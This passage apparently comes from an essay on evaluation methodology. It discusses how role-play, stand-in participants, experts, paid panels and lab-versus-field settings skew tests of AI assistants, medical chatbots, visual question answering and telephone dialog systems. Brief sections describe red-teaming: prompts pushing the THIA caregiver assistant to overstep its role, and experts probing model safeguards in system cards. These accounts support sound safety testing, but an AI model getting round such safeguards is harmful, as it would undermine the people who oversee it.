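One of Dhamija's colleagues, who had reviewed the paper, replied in the comments. He pointed out that people do forget passwords, and that disliking being watched doesn't make someone better at noticing warnings. Patrick had also objected that the researchers never checked whether participants saw any risk in logging in. The colleague answered that the study was meant to show that users don't understand the risk.

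The classroom pressures Patrick describes matter mostly for the absolute figures. All three groups worked in the same building with the same task sheets, so these pressures don't readily explain why people using their own accounts were more careful at the final warning. But because of them, we can't safely conclude that 36% of bank customers would ignore that warning at home.

He proposes asking participants to prepare an investment plan, which at some point requires them to check their bank balance. Logging in is then a side task, and participants don't know that the researchers are watching it. An evaluator who wants to know whether people check an AI assistant's claims could likewise have them plan a real purchase with the assistant, and never mention checking.

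### Study passwords and real ones

Researchers can compare the passwords people create in a study with the passwords the same people already use. In 2013 a German team did this for 645 participants, some online and some in a laboratory, with and without priming. About 30% did not behave in the study as they did in real life, but the team concluded that such studies still produce useful data.

Unlike the bank study, which compared different people, this design can show whether any one person became less careful. It can also reveal errors that can cancel out in an average, such as when some people choose weaker passwords for a study than for their own account and others choose stronger ones.

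Mazurek, Komanduri and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Password Guessability for an Entire University*, studied the real passwords of more than 25,000 staff and students. These resembled passwords collected in research studies with similar rules more consistently than they resembled passwords leaked from low-value accounts. The leaked passwords were real, but people had little reason to protect the accounts they came from, and here they were a worse guide than artificial data from a more similar situation.

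People can invent a password in a few seconds using their own habits, but playing a patient in a long conversation depends much more on things they don't have.

### 1,298 people with someone else's symptoms

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a health problem. They recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and paid them £2.25 each. They randomly assigned each person to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's.

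Three doctors wrote ten cases, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the right response to each. One case begins "You are playing the part of a 20-year-old male patient" and describes a severe headache that came on suddenly during a Friday night at the cinema. Each case gives the symptoms and a short history, then describes the patient's life (this one is studying electrical engineering), and then covers medical history and habits such as smoking and diet. The researchers included irrelevant details so that participants would have to pick out what mattered.

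The cases were first written in the third person, then changed to the second after three small pilots. Participants may find "you have a headache" easier to imagine than "he has a headache", but they still don't feel the pain. The cases were also assigned at random, so a retired woman could be asked to play the student.

Participants did up to two cases each, which gave 600 responses per group. For each case they chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had influenced their choice. An answer counted as correct if at least one of those conditions was on a list drawn up by four other doctors. The researchers also gave the full briefs to the models alone and asked them the same questions.

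| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

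On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots, which implies that the control group succeeded in no more than about 48% of cases. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right level of care, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

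### Where the right answers were lost

The first loss happened because participants gave the models less information than the full brief contained. The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the first message contained only part of the information needed, and in 7 of those 16 the participant mentioned further symptoms later. Because the sample is small, the true share of incomplete first messages could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%. In a gallstones case, the participant never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

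Unlike the MultiWOZ participants who copied their briefs, these people left out facts they had just been given. One of them seems to have held back information to test the model's suggestions later.

Small omissions could change the advice people received. Two people assigned the case of bleeding around the brain both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

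The second loss, between the conversation and the participant's final answer, was larger. Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations but reached the final answer less than half as often. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly more than for the models, so participants were poor at separating good suggestions from bad ones.

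The scoring probably accounts for some of this second loss. One match was enough and wrong guesses weren't penalized, so a longer list was more likely to be right. A participant who read two suggestions and wrote down only one could leave out the correct one. For the level of care, everyone picked exactly one answer, so list length couldn't affect the score, and the gap was much smaller. The models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time on average, and participants just under 44.2% at best. Llama 3 alone was not significantly better than the people who used it. Quoting only 94.9% and 34.5% makes the gap look bigger than it was for the level of care, the decision that matters most to a patient.

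### Patients played by a language model

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients. They gave it the same cases, told it that it had no medical knowledge, and had it consult each of the three models, in 300 conversations total. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, both more often than the human participants did.

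The simulated results were also much more uniform than the human ones. For the level of care, 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case were either right in all ten attempts or wrong in all ten. Simulated scores were only weakly related to human scores for the level of care, and not at all for naming conditions, so a developer could not have used them to predict which cases people would struggle with. Medical licensing exam questions on the same conditions were no better as a guide.

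GPT-4o did much better than people with the same briefs, even though it has no body, no memories of being ill and nothing at stake. Someone without symptoms can therefore succeed by conversation alone, if they read the brief carefully and pass on what it contains. Acting may still have affected the people, though. A language model doesn't get bored, and it may use medical knowledge it has been told to forget.

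### Was it the conversation or the acting?

The researchers conclude that the problem lies in how people and chatbots interact, and that developers should test with people before release. The control group is good evidence for this. Its members were also acting, for the same fee and with the same cases, but were better at naming conditions, so acting alone can't explain why the people with chatbots did worse. It also doesn't explain why GPT-4o gave opposite advice to two people who both described a terrible headache and a stiff neck. A real patient might also forget to mention that the headache came on suddenly, because people don't know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors learn to interview them.

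The other explanation is that part of the shortfall comes from people acting out symptoms they never felt. Someone who had really developed a sudden, severe headache in the cinema would probably mention how quickly it came on. If a chatbot suggested meningitis, they could check whether their neck was stiff, and they would have a strong reason to read the reply twice. Participants worked from a one-paragraph description and were paid £2.25. Participants' lack of fear might also help explain why every group underestimated the urgency, though real patients play down their symptoms too.

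The control group only rules out an effect of acting that is the same with every tool. Acting might hurt participants' results more in a chat than in a search. Someone searching a health website can use a few words from the brief to find a page of symptoms, then compare it with the case. But a chatbot may ask when the pain started, what makes it worse and whether it has happened before, and the brief may not include the answers.

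Bean and colleagues used written cases to limit the risk to participants, and acknowledge that this let them study the interaction "without taking into account participants' feelings of urgency and stress". They recommend moving to more realistic tests once models succeed with scenarios. That order makes sense for safety, but if acting makes chatbots look worse than they are, some that would have helped real patients could fail at the first stage.

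The trial is good evidence that these people, playing these patients, gained nothing from the chatbots they were given. It is much weaker evidence that about a third of real patients would identify their condition. People retelling the result can easily leave out the role-play. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) says that real users in the trial "conveyed their own problem", which none of them did. The researchers also go beyond their data in their web summary, where they write that "people are better off not using chatbots". In the trial, people who weren't given a chatbot were better at naming conditions, but the groups were about equal at choosing care.

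### The models have changed

The trial ran from August to October 2024, so all three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether people using them would benefit.

Two papers from August 2026 test newer models, but without human participants. For *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote four cases that open with the kind of vague message Bean's participants often sent, such as "leg sore maybe pulled it". They tried each case on three models. In 9 of the 12 combinations, the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When the models were instructed to ask questions first, none of the first replies gave self-care advice. In one case, a vomiting patient had diabetes and had skipped insulin, but without that instruction, none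 of the models began by asking about long-term illness or regular medicines.

*CARE-Bench* (2026) found that the 11 models it tested were poor by default at judging how urgently patients need care. Instructions helped, but serious errors remained. With instructions, for example, GPT-5.5 missed only 9.8% of urgent cases but recommended care in 56.9% of the cases that didn't need it.

These results make it plausible that incomplete first messages still cause trouble. They don't measure how often people with a newer model would notice and use a correct suggestion, the step where Bean's participants lost the most. The 34.5% figure comes from 2024 models.

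### A study that could separate the two explanations

Researchers could recruit people waiting to see a doctor about a minor complaint. They would randomly assign each person to ask about their own complaint or to play an earlier patient from a three-part brief like Bean's, and to use either an assistant or their usual sources. Everyone would then see a doctor, whose findings would supply the answer key. Since all the participants are patients and the acted cases come from the same clinics, the main remaining difference between the people acting and the people asking for themselves would be whose symptoms they describe.

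The quantity of interest is a difference between two differences:

effect of acting = (assistant − usual sources, own complaint) − (assistant − usual sources, acted complaint)

Suppose that 34% of people playing a patient get the right answer with the assistant and 47% without it, a difference of −13 points. Among people with their own complaints, the figures are 45% and 48%, a difference of −3 points. Role-play would then account for 10 of the 13 points of the assistant's apparent harm. If the two differences were about the same, the researchers' explanation would hold.

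Such a study would need about 1,340 people, or roughly 335 in each of the four groups, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 15-point effect if success rates are around 40%. That is slightly more people than Bean and colleagues recruited. Detecting a 10-point effect would take about 3,000.

The result would be more informative if the researchers paid half of the people playing patients a bonus for the right answer. This would help show whether the gap comes from a lack of motivation or a lack of symptoms. If the bonus closed the gap, evaluators could improve acted tests cheaply. The researchers could also give some of the people playing patients the earlier patient's own description instead of a doctor's tidy summary, to see how much the summary helps.

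Nobody could ethically run this study on people with suspected bleeding around the brain, and even with minor complaints, a clinician would have to check the advice before anyone followed it. Evaluators would still have to rely on acting for emergencies, and assume that acting affects the results similarly for a sore knee and a sudden, terrible headache.

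## Who takes part, and what role experts are given

Dana owns her home, so she would be the wrong participant for the deposit study even if she could play a tenant perfectly. A prospective user is someone who would have reason to use the assistant outside the study, in this case a tenant whose landlord is withholding their deposit. Evaluators often use stand-ins instead, who are cheaper and easier to find. Older research on software that answers questions about pictures gives some idea of the problems this can cause.

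### Sighted people asking for blind people

The VQA (visual question answering) dataset appeared in 2015 with more than 750,000 questions about photographs. The needs of blind people partly inspired it, but the questions were written by sighted crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for small fees. De Vries and colleagues reprint the instructions, which describe a robot that can recognise objects, scenes and facial expressions. The workers' task was to "stump this smart robot" with a question that any human could easily answer by looking at the picture.

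A blind person who asks which soup is in a tin wants the answer and isn't trying to stump a robot. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) published more than 31,000 questions that blind people had asked through a phone app. They took a photograph and spoke their question, most often "What is this?" Some began with "Hi" or "Please", and some recordings started late and lost the first words, as in "oven set to thanks?" The photographers couldn't check whether a picture was blurred or a finger covered the lens, and about 28% of the questions could not be answered from the photograph.

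Many questions also required reading something, such as an oven dial or a banknote. De Vries and colleagues put the share at 21%. In *Towards VQA Models That Can Read*, Singh, Natarajan and colleagues (2019) give it as "up to 21%" and attribute the figure to a separate VizWiz study.

Three leading models trained on the second version of VQA had an accuracy of about 0.14 on the blind people's questions, compared with 0.75 for humans. Further training on VizWiz raised the models' accuracy to about 0.47. The breakdown by answer type implies that roughly three-quarters of this gain came from recognising unanswerable questions. The models had had little practice at this because VQA's crowdworkers had asked answerable questions about clear pictures.

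The comparison can't isolate the effect of recruiting sighted participants, because the photographs, the speech and the purpose of asking also differed. But a developer of a product for blind people would encounter all these differences together.

Those models are long obsolete, and general assistants now accept photographs directly. Researchers continued to use stand-ins for a while afterwards. Singh and colleagues gave blind people's needs as a reason for building a new dataset, then collected its 45,336 questions from sighted people, partly because so many VizWiz questions were unanswerable. Later work has drawn more on the users themselves. *Visual question answering* (2025), a survey of the field, lists datasets that extend VizWiz to private information and to finding the part of a picture that supports an answer. For *ROSA* (2025), researchers found that the text was tilted or the wrong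 way round in nearly 20% of a set of VizWiz photographs containing text. They interviewed visually impaired people about how they take pictures and used the answers to build new test sets.

### Four jobs for an expert

Evaluators sometimes choose experts over ordinary users. But studies described as involving experts can differ greatly, and a layperson may even play the expert.

| Arrangement | In the deposit study | What is realistic | What is not |
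|---|---|---|---|
| Expert as a user in their own field | A housing lawyer asks about a client's lease | The vocabulary, the follow-up questions and the doubts | The case, if the lawyer picked it to test the assistant |
| Expert acting as a layperson | The lawyer plays Sam | The legal problem | What Sam leaves out or misunderstands |
| Layperson acting as an expert | Dana plays a lawyer advising Sam | The first question, if the brief supplies it | Whatever depends on training |
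| Expert as writer or grader | The lawyer writes the brief or the answer key | The standard for a good answer | The lawyer's guess at which problems tenants have |

A lawyer playing Sam would mention the dated photo without being asked, because lawyers know it matters. As with Dana, the assistant would get no credit for asking about evidence. The lawyer could hold the photo back, but the evaluators would then be testing the assistant against a lawyer's idea of what tenants forget.

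Spider is a set of questions about databases that de Vries and colleagues discuss. Eleven computer science students who knew SQL, a language for querying databases, wrote the questions, with instructions to cover various SQL patterns. One question asks for customers who bought 'product "food"', which reads like a translation of the query. A shop manager who had never seen the table would probably ask who buys food.

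Dana has the opposite difficulty when she plays the lawyer. Her brief can include the question of whether the stain counts as fair wear and tear. If the assistant replies that this depends on the age of the carpet and the wording of the inventory, a lawyer would know what to ask next, or would object that the answer had missed something. Dana doesn't know enough law to do either, so her conversation shows little about how well the assistant serves lawyers beyond the first reply.

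### Staff standing in for caregivers

In July 2026 the research organisation NORC published a test of THIA, an assistant for people who look after older adults. THIA is used only in research studies, and NORC tested it before any participants used it. According to the *THIA Red-Teaming Summary* (2026), the testers were five NORC staff from outside the project team, including health communication researchers, data scientists and "non-technical staff simulating lay users".

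The testers used 28 prompts covering safety, reliability and how well THIA served different groups. Some prompts pushed it to overstep its role, others described a crisis, and others repeated a question in new words. The scorers rated each response as appropriate, borderline or a failure. They recorded no failures on the prompts about clinical limits or crises, and found no invented sources. But they found that THIA repeated users' names after those users disclosed a crisis, tailored its advice too little to people's cultures and circumstances, and displayed citations inconsistently. NORC added a filter for the names and worked on the other two problems.

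Using stand-ins is reasonable here, since one tester is enough to reveal that an assistant repeats a name. The summary's rating of "strong" safety needs more support. Even if all 28 prompts had been a random sample of caregivers' messages and none had produced a failure, the true failure rate could still have been as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. Only some of the 28 prompts tested safety, and NORC's testers chose those to be difficult, so they can't be used to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use.

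The summary doesn't describe how the non-technical staff prepared to simulate lay users. They may well have lacked medical knowledge, which would make them better stand-ins than doctors. But an employee of a research organisation who has been asked to test a product is still in a different position from a daughter whose father has refused his tablets three nights in a row.

### Who wrote HealthBench

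OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test models on 5,000 health conversations. It involved 262 physicians who had practised across 60 countries. *Medmarks* (2026), which reuses the test, explains that a language model generated most of the conversations from types of situation that physicians had listed. Others came from physicians trying to make models fail, and from a collection of common health searches. The physicians then wrote a rubric for each conversation, listing points that a good reply should include or avoid.

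The physicians therefore worked mainly as writers and graders, and some as adversarial users. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* correctly described the conversations as simulations, but *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a later survey of conversational tests, describes HealthBench as built from "real-world healthcare conversations". A reader who relied on that description would take a HealthBench score as evidence about what patients type.

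In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) classify the same conversations as coming from "simulated users". They examined six public sets of health questions and found 73 that involved suicidal thoughts. Of these, 62 came from a set of about 5,100 posts that people had written on medical forums. Nine came from HealthBench and two sets of fitness-tracker questions combined, although HealthBench alone is about as large as the forum set. Forums may attract people with different problems, so the physicians' lists may not be the cause of the difference. Still, nine cases are too few to show how an assistant handles people with suicidal thoughts.

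A newer version, HealthBench Professional, puts experts in the role of users in their own field. *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a diagnostic system tested with it, reports that the 525 tasks came from 15,079 conversations that physicians had with a model. The tasks cover consultations, paperwork and medical research, and some are deliberate attempts to cause errors. Having doctors ask the questions makes them more realistic. But the developers kept only about 3.5% of the conversations, selecting for informative cases, so the score doesn't estimate how often a doctor gets a good answer in ordinary use. Physicians' own written answers scored 0.437, which suggests that the rubrics require more than a competent doctor usually writes down.

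### Experts in system cards

When AI companies release a model, they usually publish a system card, a document about its abilities, risks and testing. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview covers expert red teaming on biological risks and two "uplift trials", which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. *Section 2*, a separate summary of the card, reports that two experts in defence against chemical weapons did the red teaming on chemical risks. In the virology trial, participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

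A chemist can tell whether a model's instructions would work, which most people can't. But the chemist would also fill gaps in the instructions without noticing, and so might overestimate how much the instructions would help a beginner. The trial instead measures what people actually manage to do with the model's help. With only two experts, it is also hard to know whether another two would have reached the same view.

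These documents now rely more on expert judgement. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a September 2026 commentary on a later Anthropic card, complains that the company's evaluations of the most serious risks have drifted from formal tests to "largely vibe checks", because models keep getting top marks on the formal tests. In its June 2026 card, Anthropic called its conclusion on biological risk from Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models.

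Role-play is less of a problem when the people being played are also experts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card describes "expert humans and external testers" looking for gaps in the model's safeguards. A security specialist trying to break a safeguard does much the same thing as a skilled attacker, but with a different motive.

### What experts catch, and the mistakes they don't make

The best argument for experts is that laypeople miss things. Before releasing the VizWiz photographs, Gurari and colleagues had crowdworkers flag any that could identify someone, and they flagged 4,626. Two in-house experts then went through the rest and removed another 2,693. They thought of risks that few other people would, such as that a menu from a local restaurant shows roughly where someone lives, and that a local library may keep a list of its blind members. The experts were working from a longer list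 of dangers, so the comparison overstates their advantage. But 895 of their removals were for personally identifying information, which the crowdworkers had been told to look for.

The counterargument is that the same knowledge stops experts from making a layperson's mistakes. Rajkomar and colleagues point out that clinicians can recognise an implausible answer, while consumers can't easily tell a confident error from sound advice. When a doctor testing an assistant reports a wrong dose, the evaluators learn that the error exists, but not how many patients would have taken that dose. In Bean's study, one of two participants given the same case didn't mention that the headache came on suddenly, a detail a doctor would have included.

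Both points fit into a simple product:

rate of harm = share of conversations with a serious error × share of those errors that the user acts on

Suppose doctors playing patients get a serious error from the assistant in 4% of conversations but never act on one, so the estimated rate of harm is zero. Prospective users leave out details, so they might get a serious error in 10% of conversations and act on half of them, which makes the rate 5%. Realistic estimates of how often errors occur and how often people act on them can come only from prospective users, but counting the errors reliably requires experts. It therefore makes sense for prospective users to hold the conversations and for experts to grade them, with access to the facts of each case.

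Testing with experts first is still worthwhile, because an assistant that fails when a doctor supplies every relevant detail will probably fail patients too. Passing that test is much weaker evidence that the assistant will work for patients. Speech researchers who acted as test callers for telephone systems had a similar advantage to the doctors, since they knew how to talk to a machine.

### Paid panels

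Most evaluators who want ordinary people recruit them from online panels such as Prolific. These people are ordinary in many respects, but they can be very practised participants. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) uses the Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. They had made 712,930 submissions in a little over three years, an average of about 1,750 each. Someone with that much practice knows that a study may contain trick questions and that a quiz usually follows the reading, whereas a tenant asking an assistant for help expects neither.

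The fee rewards speed. If Dana's study pays £2 for an expected ten minutes, she earns £12 an hour at that pace and £20 an hour if she finishes in six minutes. Reading a long reply twice lowers her hourly pay. The politeness that Orne described might keep her reading to the end, but evaluators can't assume that it cancels out the incentive to hurry.

Panels also make it easy to recruit people who lack the experience being studied. Suppose 2% of a panel have had a rental deposit withheld in the past year, and 3% of the rest would falsely say they had to get into a paid study. Of every 10,000 people asked, 200 would qualify truthfully and 294 by lying, so about 60% of those who qualified would be lying. Evaluators can reduce this problem by hiding the qualifying question in a longer list, or by asking for details that only someone with a dispute would know.

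### Participants who use AI to answer

Some participants hand part of their work to a chatbot, which can distort an evaluation of an assistant. If a participant has ChatGPT write her messages, the evaluators are observing a conversation between two programs. If she has it answer the final questions, her score may have little to do with the assistant she was given.

Estimates of how often this happens vary enormously:

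| Source | Where and when | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts* | Prolific, mid-2025 | People with suspicious copying and pasting, or who admitted using AI | 8% of 50 |
| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small tasks, mid-2025 | The same | 83.7% of 49 |
| *Hybrid Panels* (2026) | Prolific, June 2026 | People who said they used AI to write or choose answers | 6% |
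| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, December 2022 to February 2026 | Submissions in which ChatGPT visibly helped with an answer | 1.0% |

Part of the disagreement comes from counting people in some studies and submissions in others. Of the 408 people in Sehgal's study, 68% had used ChatGPT for an answer at least once, but most very rarely. The 21 heaviest users accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The task also matters. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a 2026 review, reports that use approaches one third in text-heavy crowd work.

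The 1% figure is the best available for Prolific, because Sehgal and colleagues matched participants' ChatGPT histories to their submissions instead of relying on confessions or guesses. It could be too low, since 76.5% of the participants also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers didn't have. All of them were regular ChatGPT users, so the figure could also be too high for the panel as a whole. Help from ChatGPT was more common in longer and better-paid studies, and evaluations of assistants are often longer and better paid.

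Secret AI use in a control group shrinks the measured benefit of an assistant. Suppose 60% of people get the right answer with the assistant and 40% without AI. If 1% of the control group secretly use a chatbot that helps just as much, the measured gap shrinks from 20 points to 19.8. At the rate Xu and Malkin suspected on Mechanical Turk, it would shrink to about 3 points, and the evaluators might conclude that the assistant was nearly useless.

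Researchers also worry about AI agents that complete whole surveys on their own. Andrew Gordon and colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026). They detected agents in 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in at most 1% elsewhere. Differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform were several times larger than any effect of AI. Gordon works for Prolific, as Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* notes, so the company has an interest in the result. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) is less reassuring, as between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed its tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

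The usual safeguards are weak. Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions in Sehgal's study, including all 60 with a recorded payment decision where the instructions had clearly banned AI. Prolific's detector for AI-written answers checks only open-ended ones, but about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, like those to the three questions at the end of Dana's session. Xu and Malkin found no suspected AI use among 50 Prolific participants they asked not to use it, and four suspected cases among 50 they didn't ask. The difference could be chance, but the request takes little effort. Evaluators could check more effectively by recording keystrokes and pasted text, which in a chat study they can do for every message as well as the final answers.

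## What changes between the laboratory and the field

Even when a participant in a laboratory test has a real problem instead of a scripted one, such as a tenant fighting for his deposit, he still has a fee, a time limit and a researcher who will read the conversation. A field evaluation removes most of these conditions by studying people who use an assistant for their own purposes in their usual surroundings. It costs more and gives evaluators less control, and researchers have disagreed for over twenty years about whether it reveals anything that a good laboratory test would miss. The most direct comparisons of laboratory and field evaluations are older than chat assistants and involve handheld computers and telephone services.

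### Nurses in a mock ward and a real one

MobileWard, a prototype patient record on a handheld computer, changed what it displayed according to the nurse's location, the time of day and the patients' condition. In *Is it Worth the Hassle?* (2004), Kjeldskov, Skov and colleagues had twelve nurses try it.

Six nurses used MobileWard in a laboratory furnished as hospital rooms joined by a corridor, with students playing the patients. They carried out assigned tasks, such as measuring temperature and blood pressure, in sessions of 20 to 40 minutes. The other six used it during their normal morning routine at a Danish hospital, with real patients, for 15 minutes on average. Researchers then reviewed the recordings and listed the usability problems, meaning anything about the system that confused or hindered a nurse.

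| | Mock ward | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Critical problems (8 in all) | 8 | 7 |
| Serious problems (19) | 18 | 10 |
| Cosmetic problems (10) | 10 | 6 |
| All problems (37) | 36 | 23 |
| Average per nurse | 18.8 | 11.8 |
| Researchers' time | 34 hours | 65 hours |

The hospital tests took almost twice as much work and revealed only one additional problem, which was that some nurses were unsure whether the system had correctly saved the data they entered. Kjeldskov and colleagues attributed this uncertainty to the nurses doing real work, where a mistake could harm someone, and took it as a sign that the mock ward lacked some realism. They still concluded that field testing added very little.

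More problems turned up in the mock ward partly because its sessions were longer, giving nurses more time to encounter them, and because the researchers could steer nurses towards particular functions. None of the hospital nurses used the note-taking function, so the hospital sessions could not reveal its faults. But if nurses rarely take notes on a morning round, those faults will rarely affect them. Similarly, only nurses in the mock ward chose to use the device's pen, and most of them had trouble finding somewhere to put it between tasks. Kjeldskov and colleagues acknowledge that some of the extra problems might never arise in everyday use, and that their data can't show whether this is so.

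A list of problems also leaves out how many people had each one. MobileWard changed the screen by itself as nurses moved around, which confused all six nurses in the hospital but only one in the mock ward. Because the problem turned up in both places, the comparison counts it as found in the laboratory. A developer who had only the laboratory results would have known about the problem but thought it affected one nurse in six.

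The mock ward also succeeded partly because the researchers had based its tasks on an earlier field study of a hospital ward. Evaluators who invent a scenario without fieldwork don't have that advantage.

### How both sides could be right

The paper started a heated debate. Yvonne Rogers and colleagues replied in 2007 with *Why It's Worth the Hassle*. They argued that laboratory methods and measures fail to capture the complexity of the places where people use technology, as Kjeldskov and Skov (2014) recount in *Was it Worth the Hassle?*. Rogers's team found, for example, that even the time of year could considerably affect people's experience.

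Kjeldskov's team wanted a list of faults in an interface, and one nurse getting stuck is enough to identify a fault. Rogers's team wanted to know how technology fits into people's surroundings, which half an hour in a furnished room can't show. A laboratory test of the tenancy assistant could quickly show that people overlook a warning at the end of a long reply, but not whether a tenant would think to open the assistant on the evening the landlord's letter arrives.

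Kjeldskov and Skov, who had both worked on the original study, reviewed 153 later publications that cited it. Sixteen compared laboratory and field tests directly, but none repeated the original study. Some found no difference in the number of problems, and others found more in the field. The field settings also varied, from a seat on a train to a city centre at rush hour to the area just outside the researchers' own building. One paper, whose title said field tests were worth the hassle, held its field test in a school warehouse that resembled a workplace.

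Kjeldskov and Skov concluded that researchers should ask when and how to go into the field, instead of whether to go. They recommended longer studies in which researchers give up more control. They also advised against comparing methods by counting usability problems, which was how their own team had reached its conclusion in 2004.

Researchers testing AI assistants still have to choose between the laboratory and the field. *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab* (2026) describes a test in which people talked to a navigation assistant from the driver's seat of a stationary car. This is a safe way to find out whether the assistant understands references to things on its display. But it doesn't recreate the demands of traffic, where a driver may break off mid-sentence to watch a cyclist.

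### Recruited callers and the public

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran Let's Go, an automated telephone service that gave out bus times in Pittsburgh. It answered the transport authority's information line after the human operators had gone home. Callers gave their starting point, destination and travel time, and the system looked for a bus.

Ai, Raux and colleagues (2007), in *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users*, compared calls from the public with calls from people they had recruited. To make their laboratory test typical, they first surveyed 15 studies of systems that people talk to. Each had between 10 and 72 participants, mostly students or colleagues from outside the project. One study recruited likely users, through a market research company. Two had people call from outside the laboratory, and another two used driving simulators.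 All but one gave people fixed tasks in a fixed order. Most paid people simply for taking part, while two offered a bonus for completing the tasks.

Researchers still recruit from universities. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) recruited 77 people at two local universities and paid each $25 for about an hour and a half. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), on when people leave a task to an assistant, lists as a limitation that every participant was a native English-speaking undergraduate.

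Ai and colleagues followed the most common practice. They brought 39 people from the University of Pittsburgh into a laboratory, gave them two minutes to try the system, and asked them to make three calls from a landline. To limit priming, they used maps and pictures to show the journeys and times. They compared 102 of these calls with 200 that the public made over four days.

The recruited callers completed 80.7% of their calls, while the public completed 67% of theirs. A call counted as complete if the system gathered enough information to search its timetable and report a result, so neither figure measures how many callers were told about the right bus. The laboratory figure might have been higher with easier tasks, because one of the three journeys required a change of bus, which the system wasn't designed to handle.

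Recruited callers said more in each turn, took more turns and spoke faster than the public. The public more often interrupted the system, asked for help and pressed keys instead of speaking. Ai and colleagues transcribed the callers' first turns by hand and found that 20% of the public's opening turns contained only background noise, compared with 2% in the laboratory.

Many members of the public also already knew their route and needed a time, a request the laboratory tasks left out. Most answered the opening question, "What can I do for you?", with a bus number. Recruited callers often began with a departure point or a destination, probably because their maps showed a journey. Using pictures kept these callers from repeating the researchers' wording, but the researchers still chose what they would ask for.

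A designer could go wrong by relying on either group alone. Ai and colleagues suggest that help messages should be short for the public, who tend to interrupt before the end, but could contain more for recruited callers. They found no significant difference between the groups in how often the system asked for information or checked that it had understood.

*Evaluation of a spoken dialogue system with usability tests* (Turunen, Hakulinen and Kainulainen, 2006) had already reported similar differences between usability tests and 30 months of real use for another bus timetable system. The largest was in how often callers explicitly asked to quit, at 65% in usability tests and 3% in real use, where people at home can just hang up.

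### When the better system came second

If laboratory testing raised every system's score by about 14 points above its score in the field, evaluators could still use it to pick the best system. Schechter and colleagues hoped for something like this from role-play in their bank study, but the Spoken Dialog Challenge of 2010 shows how that hope can prove wrong.

*Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010* (Black, Burger and colleagues, 2011) compared results from a controlled test with results from public calls to the Let's Go line. Four teams, including the one at Carnegie Mellon, supplied systems. The test callers were mainly speech researchers from around the world, usually in quiet surroundings, and few of them knew Pittsburgh. Each received eight scenarios, presented mostly in pictures, and called every system twice. The organisers then dropped one system, which had connection problems and poor results.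 In July and August 2010, the other three took turns answering the public, for 14 days each.

The table shows the share of calls that ended in a correct answer, with standard errors in brackets. A correct answer could be a suitable bus or an accurate statement that there wasn't one.

| | Researchers | Public | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 64.9% (5.0) | 60.3% (1.9) | −4.6 |
| System 3 | 89.4% (3.6) | 64.6% (2.3) | −24.8 |
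| System 4 | 74.6% (4.8) | 71.9% (1.7) | −2.7 |

System 3 had a clear lead over System 4 when researchers called, and was clearly behind when the public did. The standard error of a difference between two independent figures is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors:

researchers: 89.4 − 74.6 = 14.8 points, with a standard error of √(3.6² + 4.8²) = 6.0

public: 64.6 − 71.9 = −7.3 points, with a standard error of √(2.3² + 1.7²) = 2.9

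Each difference is about 2.5 times its standard error, so chance would rarely produce either one. The two differences are 22.1 points apart, or about 3.3 standard errors. This arithmetic treats every call as independent, which isn't quite right, because the same researchers called all the systems and some members of the public probably called more than once.

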